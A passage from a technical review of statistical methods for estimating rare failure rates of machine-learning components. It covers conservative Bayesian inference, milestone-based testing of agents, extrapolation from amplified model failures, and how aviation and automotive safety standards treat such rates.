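The method does not scale directly to images. With only two cells per pixel, the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give about 10^236 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate how common the image is in the compressed space. They then test a random selection of cells around existing images, using a method related to subset simulation inside each cell. This took 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10.

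The method runs on images, including images from a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot. But all the tested cells surround images that the developers already have, so the estimate leaves out any condition missing from the dataset. The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, but random changes to pixels are a poor model of fog or a dirty lens. Dong and colleagues list the real distribution within a cell as an open problem.

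### Proving part of the input space safe

If a proof shows that failures are impossible on most inputs, testers need to sample only the rest. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine proof and sampling for ordinary programs. Their tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions according to the program's branches. A solver, which is software that reasons about logical formulas, tries to prove that all inputs in a region give the same result. The tool computes the probability of each proven region exactly and samples only where the proof fails.

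Let *w* be the probability of the unproven region and *τ* the highest acceptable failure rate. If *n* samples from that region produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate is *w* × 3/*n*, so the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{3w}{\tau}$$

For a failure-rate limit of one in a billion, plain sampling takes 3 billion runs. If proofs cover 99.9% of use, 3 million runs are enough, and if proofs cover all but one in a million inputs, 3,000 are enough. These figures are calculated, not measured.

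Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs from a software verification competition and excluded 475 for reasons such as using unsupported operations or taking too long. They compared DiSE with pure sampling and with a purely symbolic method on the remaining 126.

| Method | Median half-width of the interval | Programs with an exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Purely symbolic | 0.043 | 51 |
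| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 |

DiSE did at least as well as the symbolic method on 121 programs. It did better than pure sampling on 64 programs and worse on 62, but its advantage was clearer on rare events. One test checked whether the rate of a condition that occurred on 0.67% of inputs met a given limit. DiSE needed about 520 samples for a certified answer, even when the limit was very close to the true rate. Pure sampling had no answer after 200,000 samples when the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate.

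None of this has been shown for images. The programs take a few integers as input, and these inputs follow a known operating distribution. The programs also have branches that split the inputs into large regions. An image classifier has none of these properties. According to Dong and colleagues, the regions that formal tools can prove safe for neural networks are usually even smaller than their cells.

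The formula can still help when the proof concerns the system around the classifier. Suppose a simple, verified rule lets the car use a classifier's output only near pedestrian crossings, and 2% of images are taken there. The testers then need one-fiftieth as many images, all taken near crossings.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a component before the final test. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that a complete prior adds assumptions nobody can justify, and that these assumptions can dominate the result when a test produces few or no failures.

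Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the remaining error rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes.

Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the RER is at most *g*, and let *r* be the required limit, which is higher than *g*. For a test without failures, the most pessimistic prior has only two possible values. With probability *θ*, the RER is exactly *g*, the worst value that fits the claim. With probability 1 − *θ*, it is just above *r*, so the component misses the requirement but has the best possible chance of passing the test anyway. After *n* inputs without a certain error, the confidence that the requirement is met is at least

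$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-r)^n}$$

Suppose the required limit is 1 in 10,000 and *g* is 1 in 100,000. The table shows how many inputs without a certain error are needed for 95% confidence. Plain testing would need 30,000 such inputs.

| Prior confidence that the RER is at most 1 in 100,000 | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

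A prior confidence of 50% does not reduce the number of samples needed, and at 95% the conclusion follows without any test. The prior claim also has to be stricter than the requirement. If *g* equals *r*, the two possible values are practically the same, so no number of results without a failure can raise the confidence above *θ*.

If the component makes one definite error on the 8,300 inputs, the confidence in the third row falls from 95% to 17%, even if the assessors can rule out failure rates below one in a million. If they can't rule out such low rates, the confidence falls to zero, because the most pessimistic prior could include a rate so low that the observed error would be practically impossible.

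The main dispute is about where the prior confidence comes from. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) concludes that the method could reduce road testing to a feasible amount if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high. But gaining that confidence by testing takes more inputs than it saves. Showing with 90% confidence that the RER is at most 1 in 100,000 takes 230,000 inputs without a failure, and the resulting prior saves only about 22,000. The method is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence for that confidence already exists for another reason.

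One possible source of prior knowledge is an earlier version of the same system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that carries over confidence from before a software change, assuming the change was an improvement. It also mentions a staged approach, in which a small fleet starts under tight limits and expands as evidence of safe operation accumulates. For neural networks, Dong and colleagues consider the necessary prior knowledge quite hard to gather and offer their cell-based estimates as a source. Given the problems with those estimates, an earlier version tested under the same conditions seems more credible. The developers would still have to show that retraining did not introduce new failures.

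### Extrapolating from common failures

Another option is to measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. Reichherzer and colleagues start with two versions of a language model, a base model and one that they have trained further to write secure code. For each next word, they compare the probabilities that the two versions assign, and exaggerate the difference in the direction of the base model:

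$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{secure}}) + \text{constant}$$

Setting *α* to −1 gives the secure model, 0 gives the base model, and values above 0 give models that become less secure as *α* increases. In the main example, the secure and base models each typically produced no failures in 2,000 attempts, while the model at *α* = 4.5 produced 124 failures in 1,024 attempts.

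The logarithm of the failure rate rose roughly in a straight line with *α*, so the researchers could extend the line back to *α* = 0 and −1. They could compute its slope from the 124 failures, without measuring the failure rate at several values of *α*, because the slope equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failed outputs change with *α*.

Across 41 test cases, with failure rates down to less than 1 in 10,000, 37 of the extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. The worst underestimate was about eight times too low. On the task where importance sampling was 60 to 80 times too low, extrapolation was only 31% too high. Accuracy within a factor of three is good for deciding whether training has reduced a failure, but a safety argument needs an upper bound, and no theorem guarantees that the line stays straight. The evidence also comes only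 from short programming tasks and a single model with 8 billion parameters.

In the slope study, a lognormal distribution fitted to the 1,000 plain runs gave a failure probability 2.7 times as high as importance sampling did. This overestimate erred on the safe side, but a different curve or slope could just as easily produce an underestimate.

In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied the related problem of how likely a language model is to choose a particular next word on a random input. Parulekar and Liu repeated their tests on three small models, for words with probabilities between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100,000. The reference values came from about 4 billion random inputs.

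Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest words and so estimated zero. Wu and Hilton's alternative splits the model's internal state for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns *n* observed states into *n*² artificial ones, but assumes the two parts are independent. Its estimates were never zero but tended to be too high, especially for the rarest words.

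Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of subset simulation on the internal states. Its estimates were centred closer to the truth than those from Wu and Hilton's method, but they were more scattered, and some were far too low. Which method did better depended on how errors were weighted. Wu and Hilton's did better when underestimates counted much more than overestimates, as they should in a safety argument.

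Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to larger numbers of queries instead. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method measures how likely each query in a small evaluation set is to produce an unwanted answer. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the risk at the scale of actual use.

### Testing a chain one step at a time

If a failure requires several events in a row, testers can measure each event separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several milestones, where completing the task is the unwanted event. The testers start the agent at each milestone and let it try from there.

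In a published evaluation of a task with four milestones, the agent failed all ten attempts at each one. These forty failures give an upper bound of 8.8% on the success probability per milestone, at 97.5% confidence. The probability of passing all four in one run is then at most 0.088⁴, or 6 in 100,000. Establishing this bound with complete runs would take about 61,000 of them.

How relevant this is to actual use depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

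- If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The record then covers at least 169 attempts by a simple formula, and 185 by a computer-assisted proof.
- If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. The record then covers just 10 attempts.

Multiplying helps only if the agent's chance of success at each milestone stays within the tested limit, whatever has happened before, and the tests do not check this. If a hidden cause makes all four milestones easy at once, the probability of passing all of them can be as high as the probability of passing one. The prepared starting points may also differ from the situations an agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which estimates from milestones could be too low.

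The same assumption matters for the earlier example of a car that brakes dangerously only after ten wrong images in a row. Each correct image resets the count to zero, as with an agent that has to start again, but a reflection that stays in view is such a hidden cause and can make several images in a row wrong. Testers therefore have to use real sequences to measure how often an error continues into the next image before they can multiply error rates.

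## What can these rates support in a safety argument?

A safety argument has to connect test results for a component to a claim about the whole system, for example that a car brakes in time for pedestrians. In Burton's account of how failures arise, a cause such as a gap in the training data leaves the network with a weakness. An input that triggers the weakness produces a wrong output, which becomes a failure if no later step corrects it.

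### Burton's four categories of evidence

Each category concerns a different part of this chain.

| Category | What it should show | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | How often the outputs violate the safety contract | Counting failures on a representative test set |
| Evaluation of specific weaknesses | How the network copes with known sources of error | Tests with sensor noise, bad weather or rare situations |
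| Measures during operation | What share of the remaining errors the system catches | Comparing camera and radar, or driving more slowly in rain |
| Measures during design | Why weaknesses should be rare in the first place | Balancing the training data, or excluding difficult conditions from use |

In Burton's view, direct measurement is rarely enough, because a sample can miss whole regions where the network fails. The other categories help make up for this. Engineers who know what causes the errors can choose better test inputs. If they also know how many errors the later checks catch, they can use the network's errors to estimate how often the whole system fails.

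If the argument is still not convincing, the developers improve the component and go through the categories again. Burton expects that many applications will succeed only if the developers restrict where the component operates or accept that it will be unavailable more often. He calls the remaining step from the evidence to the system's real performance a "leap of faith", which should be as small as possible. His formulas list the conditions the evidence must meet but give no way to calculate how much confidence each piece adds.

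### Failure rate or quality of confidence?

Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector lists the remaining error rate (RER) and the remaining accuracy rate (RAR) as metrics for the weakness "unreliable confidence values". The cause is overconfident softmax scores, and the remedy is temperature scaling. Here, the rates measure how good the confidence scores are. But if the safety contract requires every prediction to be either correct or uncertain, the RER is also a directly measured failure rate.

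The rates depend on both the classifier and its scores:

$$\text{RER} = \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors that the threshold lets through}$$

The classifier in the 10,000-input example is wrong on 2% of inputs, and a threshold of 0.9 lets through 10% of these errors, so its RER is 0.2%. A classifier with 99.8% accuracy and no threshold has the same RER. An assessor therefore needs the accuracy and the ranking quality, as well as the RER, to judge the confidence scores.

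Temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 lowers every softmax score, so fewer predictions reach a fixed threshold, and neither the remaining error rate (RER) nor the remaining accuracy rate (RAR) can rise. Raising the threshold would have much the same effect. A lower RER after temperature scaling therefore doesn't prove that the scores have become better at separating right from wrong predictions. To find out whether they have, developers have to compare the whole RAR-against-RER curves.

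In the same row, Burton lists no measure during operation. However, rejecting uncertain predictions is one, and his third category includes estimating certainty at runtime. In safety engineering, a measure's diagnostic coverage is the share of errors it catches. In the example, the threshold catches 180 of 200 errors, so its diagnostic coverage is 90%. The four counts behind the RER and RAR therefore provide evidence for the third category as well as the first.

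### From the component to the system

Other parts of the system may still catch a certain error. A car can compare the camera's output with radar, or check whether a pedestrian has vanished implausibly from one image to the next. If the RER is 0.05% and these later checks miss 1% of the certain errors, the rate of uncorrected errors is

$$0.0005 \times 0.01 = 0.000005$$

or 5 in a million inputs. This is correct only if the 1% refers to the component's own certain errors. A figure for how often the checks fail in general can be far too low, because the same conditions may defeat both the camera and the checks.

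Suppose the certain errors are pedestrians whom the camera misses, and the later check is a radar that misses 1% of all pedestrians. It misses 20% in heavy rain, which makes up 4% of driving, and 0.2% the rest of the time. If 80% of the camera's errors happen in heavy rain, the radar misses about 16% of the pedestrians that the camera misses. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 80 in a million, 16 times the result of the simple multiplication. In the worst case, the radar misses every pedestrian that the camera misses, and the rate stays at 0.05%, or 500 in a million.

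Weather is only one possible shared cause. Two networks trained on the same images may have the same gaps, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian from several sensors at once. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), says that if a design relies on duplicated functions, the applicant should take particular care to confirm the expected improvement, for example by checking that the errors are uncorrelated.

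If testers use real errors, the rule of three implies that the checks would have to catch 300 certain errors in a row to show that they miss at most 1%. At an RER of 0.05%, the component makes 300 certain errors in about 600,000 inputs. A direct test of the whole system would need just as many inputs, without an uncorrected error, to show a rate of 5 in a million. Splitting the calculation into two factors therefore saves effort only if the testers can get realistic errors more easily, for example from a simulator.

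A complete calculation for the system also has to add the harm from fallbacks.

### Consecutive errors

Two detectors can have the same RER but differ in how their errors are spread over time. Suppose each makes 100 errors marked as certain in 100,000 images, the first in single images that are far apart and the second in five runs of 20 images. If the car ignores any change that lasts fewer than five images, it filters out all of the first detector's errors but none of the second detector's runs. At 10 images a second, each run lasts two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

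The filter also delays the reaction to a real pedestrian by about half a second, or 7 metres at that speed. A longer filter would remove more errors, but the vehicle would travel further before reacting. Burton therefore suggests that requirements may limit the number of errors in a row as well as the average failure rate. Testers can check such a limit by reporting the length of each run of errors alongside the RER.

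### Errors by class and severity

Burton points out that missed objects can be more dangerous than false alarms and also harder for later steps to detect. It may then be better for a detector to miss fewer objects, even if it raises more false alarms. The total RER can hide a change in the wrong direction. In this example, developers retrain a detector and reduce its RER from 0.05% to 0.04%:

| Certain error | RER before | RER after | Share that later checks miss | Uncorrected errors per million images |
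|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 0.01% | 0.02% | 10% | 10 before, 20 after |
| Pedestrian reported where there is none | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1% | 3 before, 1 after |
| Car labelled as a lorry | 0.01% | 0.01% | harmless | none |

The retrained detector has a lower RER but lets the car overlook twice as many pedestrians. A safety argument should therefore set a separate limit for each dangerous kind of error, with its own upper confidence bound. Checking separate limits takes more data than checking a single limit on the total, because each kind of error is rarer than all errors together.

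### The tyre-noise classifier

A project by Fraunhofer IKS and the carmaker Porsche shows how engineers can build a safety argument around one dangerous kind of error. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues describe a classifier that uses tyre noise, picked up by microphones in the wheel housings, to detect whether the road is dry. The car then adapts chassis controls such as the suspension or spoiler.

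In an earlier version, limits elsewhere in the car kept a wrong answer from doing much harm, so ordinary quality management was enough. The project examined what would happen if engineers relaxed these limits to get more benefit from the classifier. The classifier then had to meet a safety requirement that it must not report "dry" when the road is not dry. This requirement is at level B, the second lowest of the four levels in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Failing to report "dry" on a dry road only makes the car more cautious than necessary.

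During training, the algorithm creates a prototype sound pattern for each of the two classes. In use, it measures how far a new sound is from the "dry" prototype and outputs "dry" only if the distance is small enough. Otherwise it outputs "not dry", which also serves as the fallback. The distance works like a confidence score, except that a smaller value means more confidence. For this system, the RER would be the share of samples wrongly classified as "dry", and the useful part of the RAR would be the share correctly classified as "dry".

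Two further measures make a wrong "dry" less likely. The system chooses "not dry" when predictions conflict, and it combines samples from several sensors and moments before it reports "dry". These measures help less when the errors share a cause, such as an unusual road surface that makes all the samples sound dry.

Burton and colleagues also built a model of the conditions that affect the sound, including the rubber mixture, the tyre pressure and the road surface. It had far too many combinations to test, so experts removed those they considered irrelevant. For tyre dimensions, for example, they kept only the smallest and largest sizes. The team then drove the system on test tracks and public roads. When they could not explain its behaviour using the model, they revised the model. They also added difficult cases from the road to the permanent set of tests.

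The paper reports no failure rates. Burton and colleagues call the resulting safety argument convincing but leave open what statistical performance the classifier should demonstrate and when testers may stop. A limit on the RER for a wrong "dry" would answer both questions. To show that at most 1 in 10,000 samples from non-dry roads leads to a wrong "dry", testers would need to find no errors in 30,000 independent samples from such roads, taken on many different drives.

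The argument relies largely on the simplicity of the algorithm. Fewer field tests were needed because experts could inspect the prototypes and because small changes in the sound could not cause sudden jumps in the output. The inspection also revealed weaknesses. When the algorithm adjusted the "dry" prototype to the situation, it sometimes moved the prototype slightly towards the sounds of non-dry roads. Burton and colleagues expect such arguments to be harder to make for deep neural networks, so a network would need stronger statistical evidence.

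### Deriving a component's target from a system's target

The calculation can also run in reverse, from an acceptable failure rate for the system to a requirement for the component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

1. A missing or false warning counts as a minor hazard, because the pilots still look for the signs themselves. Aviation guidance allows a hazard of this kind once in 1,000 flight hours.
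2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how failures combine, assigns the sign detector a limit of 4 failures in 10,000 flights. The assessment halves this because it assumes two signs per flight, so the limit becomes 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.
3. The network processes 12 images in the time in which a warning is still useful. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
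4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The failure probability equals 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 5 in 100,000. A network that misses the sign in one of ten images could therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only 2 signs in 10,000.

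The requirement is closer to a minimum RAR than to a maximum RER. The system has no fallback for a doubtful image, so an image counts as a miss if the detector discards an uncertain detection. The detector must therefore make a certain and correct detection in at least 90% of the images that contain a sign.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Suppose 1 in 100 signs is so faded that the network misses it in 90% of images, while it misses other signs in about 9%. The average miss rate over all images is still 10%, but the system almost never confirms a faded sign, so it misses about 1% of all signs, 50 times the limit.

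Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but argues that developers can still use the model to set requirements, though not to verify them. Developers have to test the component on realistic image sequences against every requirement, including the original limit of 2 in 10,000. This is a reasonable use of the model. However, Pai also concludes that any component that meets the requirements will meet the original limit, and the faded signs show that the per-image requirement cannot guarantee this.

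By the rule of three, showing that the system misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 takes 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. The limit of 0.1 per image is a useful development goal because developers can check it with much less data. Even with a cautious formula that works for any distribution, Pai needs only about 26,400 independent images to estimate the per-image rate to within 1.2 percentage points. The requirements also leave out false alarms, which Pai says makes them too optimistic.

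Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a similar derivation for stop signs in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They start with how many missed signs would be tolerable in 1,000 miles, based, for example, on a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this number by the number of stop signs in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing one sign. The camera's frame rate and the way the car combines images then determine how many images of each sign need a correct detection.

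The resulting requirement is for the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, and to report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of images. Paterson and colleagues don't give figures for the intermediate steps, so nobody can check whether 95% is strict enough. At 10 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean a false stop sign every 10 seconds, which is tolerable only if the car waits for several detections before it brakes.

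Paterson and colleagues then replace these requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, although they warn that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance. Mean average precision is a common score for object detectors that summarises performance over a range of confidence thresholds, so it can't show how many certain errors the detector makes at the threshold the car uses.

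### What standards and regulators ask for in 2026

According to Burton (2022), ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets for each safety goal in road vehicles. The standard gives no general figure, so developers have to set the values for each function. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in 2024, covers the life cycle of an AI component, including its safety requirements and the evidence for the safety argument.

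In aviation, quantitative targets for software are a departure from normal practice. Pai explains that the existing guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and require a rigorous development process instead. Only hardware has to meet numerical targets. For machine learning, EASA expects more. If a safety assessment has to be quantitative, the performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of how likely each type of failure is. Its 2024 guidance suggests that applicants:

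- add a margin for the difference between performance on the development data and on new data;
- work out how later processing changes the failure probabilities;
- look for operating conditions in which the error rate is unusually high.

In the guidance, EASA also expects applicants to plan which data to record in use, so that they can check whether the assessment's assumptions still hold. EASA admits that probabilities in machine learning are difficult to relate to safety analyses. At first, it will not accept machine learning in equipment at the two strictest assurance levels for aircraft.

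These rules are still changing. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and took comments until August 12, 2026. The industry is also writing its own standard, ED-324. The web page of the European working group responsible for it, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

Outside these two industries, the main document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report collects methods and risk factors but does not set binding requirements. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will build on it. Voting on a draft of Part 3 of the series, which contains examples of application, closed on April 11, 2026.

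Developers can use the RER and the RAR to meet the requirements described here, even though the requirements don't mention either rate. For example, an upper confidence bound on the RER for missed pedestrians is a conservative estimate of the probability of one type of failure, which is what EASA asks for. The bound has to come from representative data, and the developers have to explain why this type of failure matters for the system. *AI Safety* (2025) similarly links the performance metrics of binary classifiers to a type of failure, in response to EASA's guidance.

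### Main evidence or one strand among several?

One argument for making statistical tests the main evidence is that developers build a network by statistical methods and cannot specify its behaviour for every input. Burton therefore expects its safety argument to need statistical claims about the remaining failures. He also criticises research on other safety metrics as fragmented, because it often improves one property without showing whether the system would become safe enough. He wants researchers to show that their methods reduce the overall rate of safety-related failures, which requires measuring that rate.

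Such tests are also feasible for some realistic targets. The 15,000 approaches needed for the aircraft system are expensive but achievable. If a component has a target of this size and the test data represent actual use, a measured failure rate can provide most of the evidence for the safety argument.

A test result depends on work done elsewhere, which is the case for treating tests as one strand of a safety argument. In the method of Paterson and colleagues, verifying the trained model is one of six stages. The others cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training and the deployment. A perfect test result against the wrong requirement would prove little. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists test results as one of seven families of evidence, along with others such as formal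 methods, expert judgement and data from actual use.

When a failure rate is too low to show by testing alone, the argument has to combine the RER with other factors, such as the share of errors that later checks miss. The argument then depends mainly on how well the developers can show that the component and the checks do not fail for the same reasons. Evidence about specific weaknesses is most valuable for this. For example, a test in heavy rain can show whether the camera and the radar miss the same pedestrians, which a good robustness score for the camera alone cannot show.
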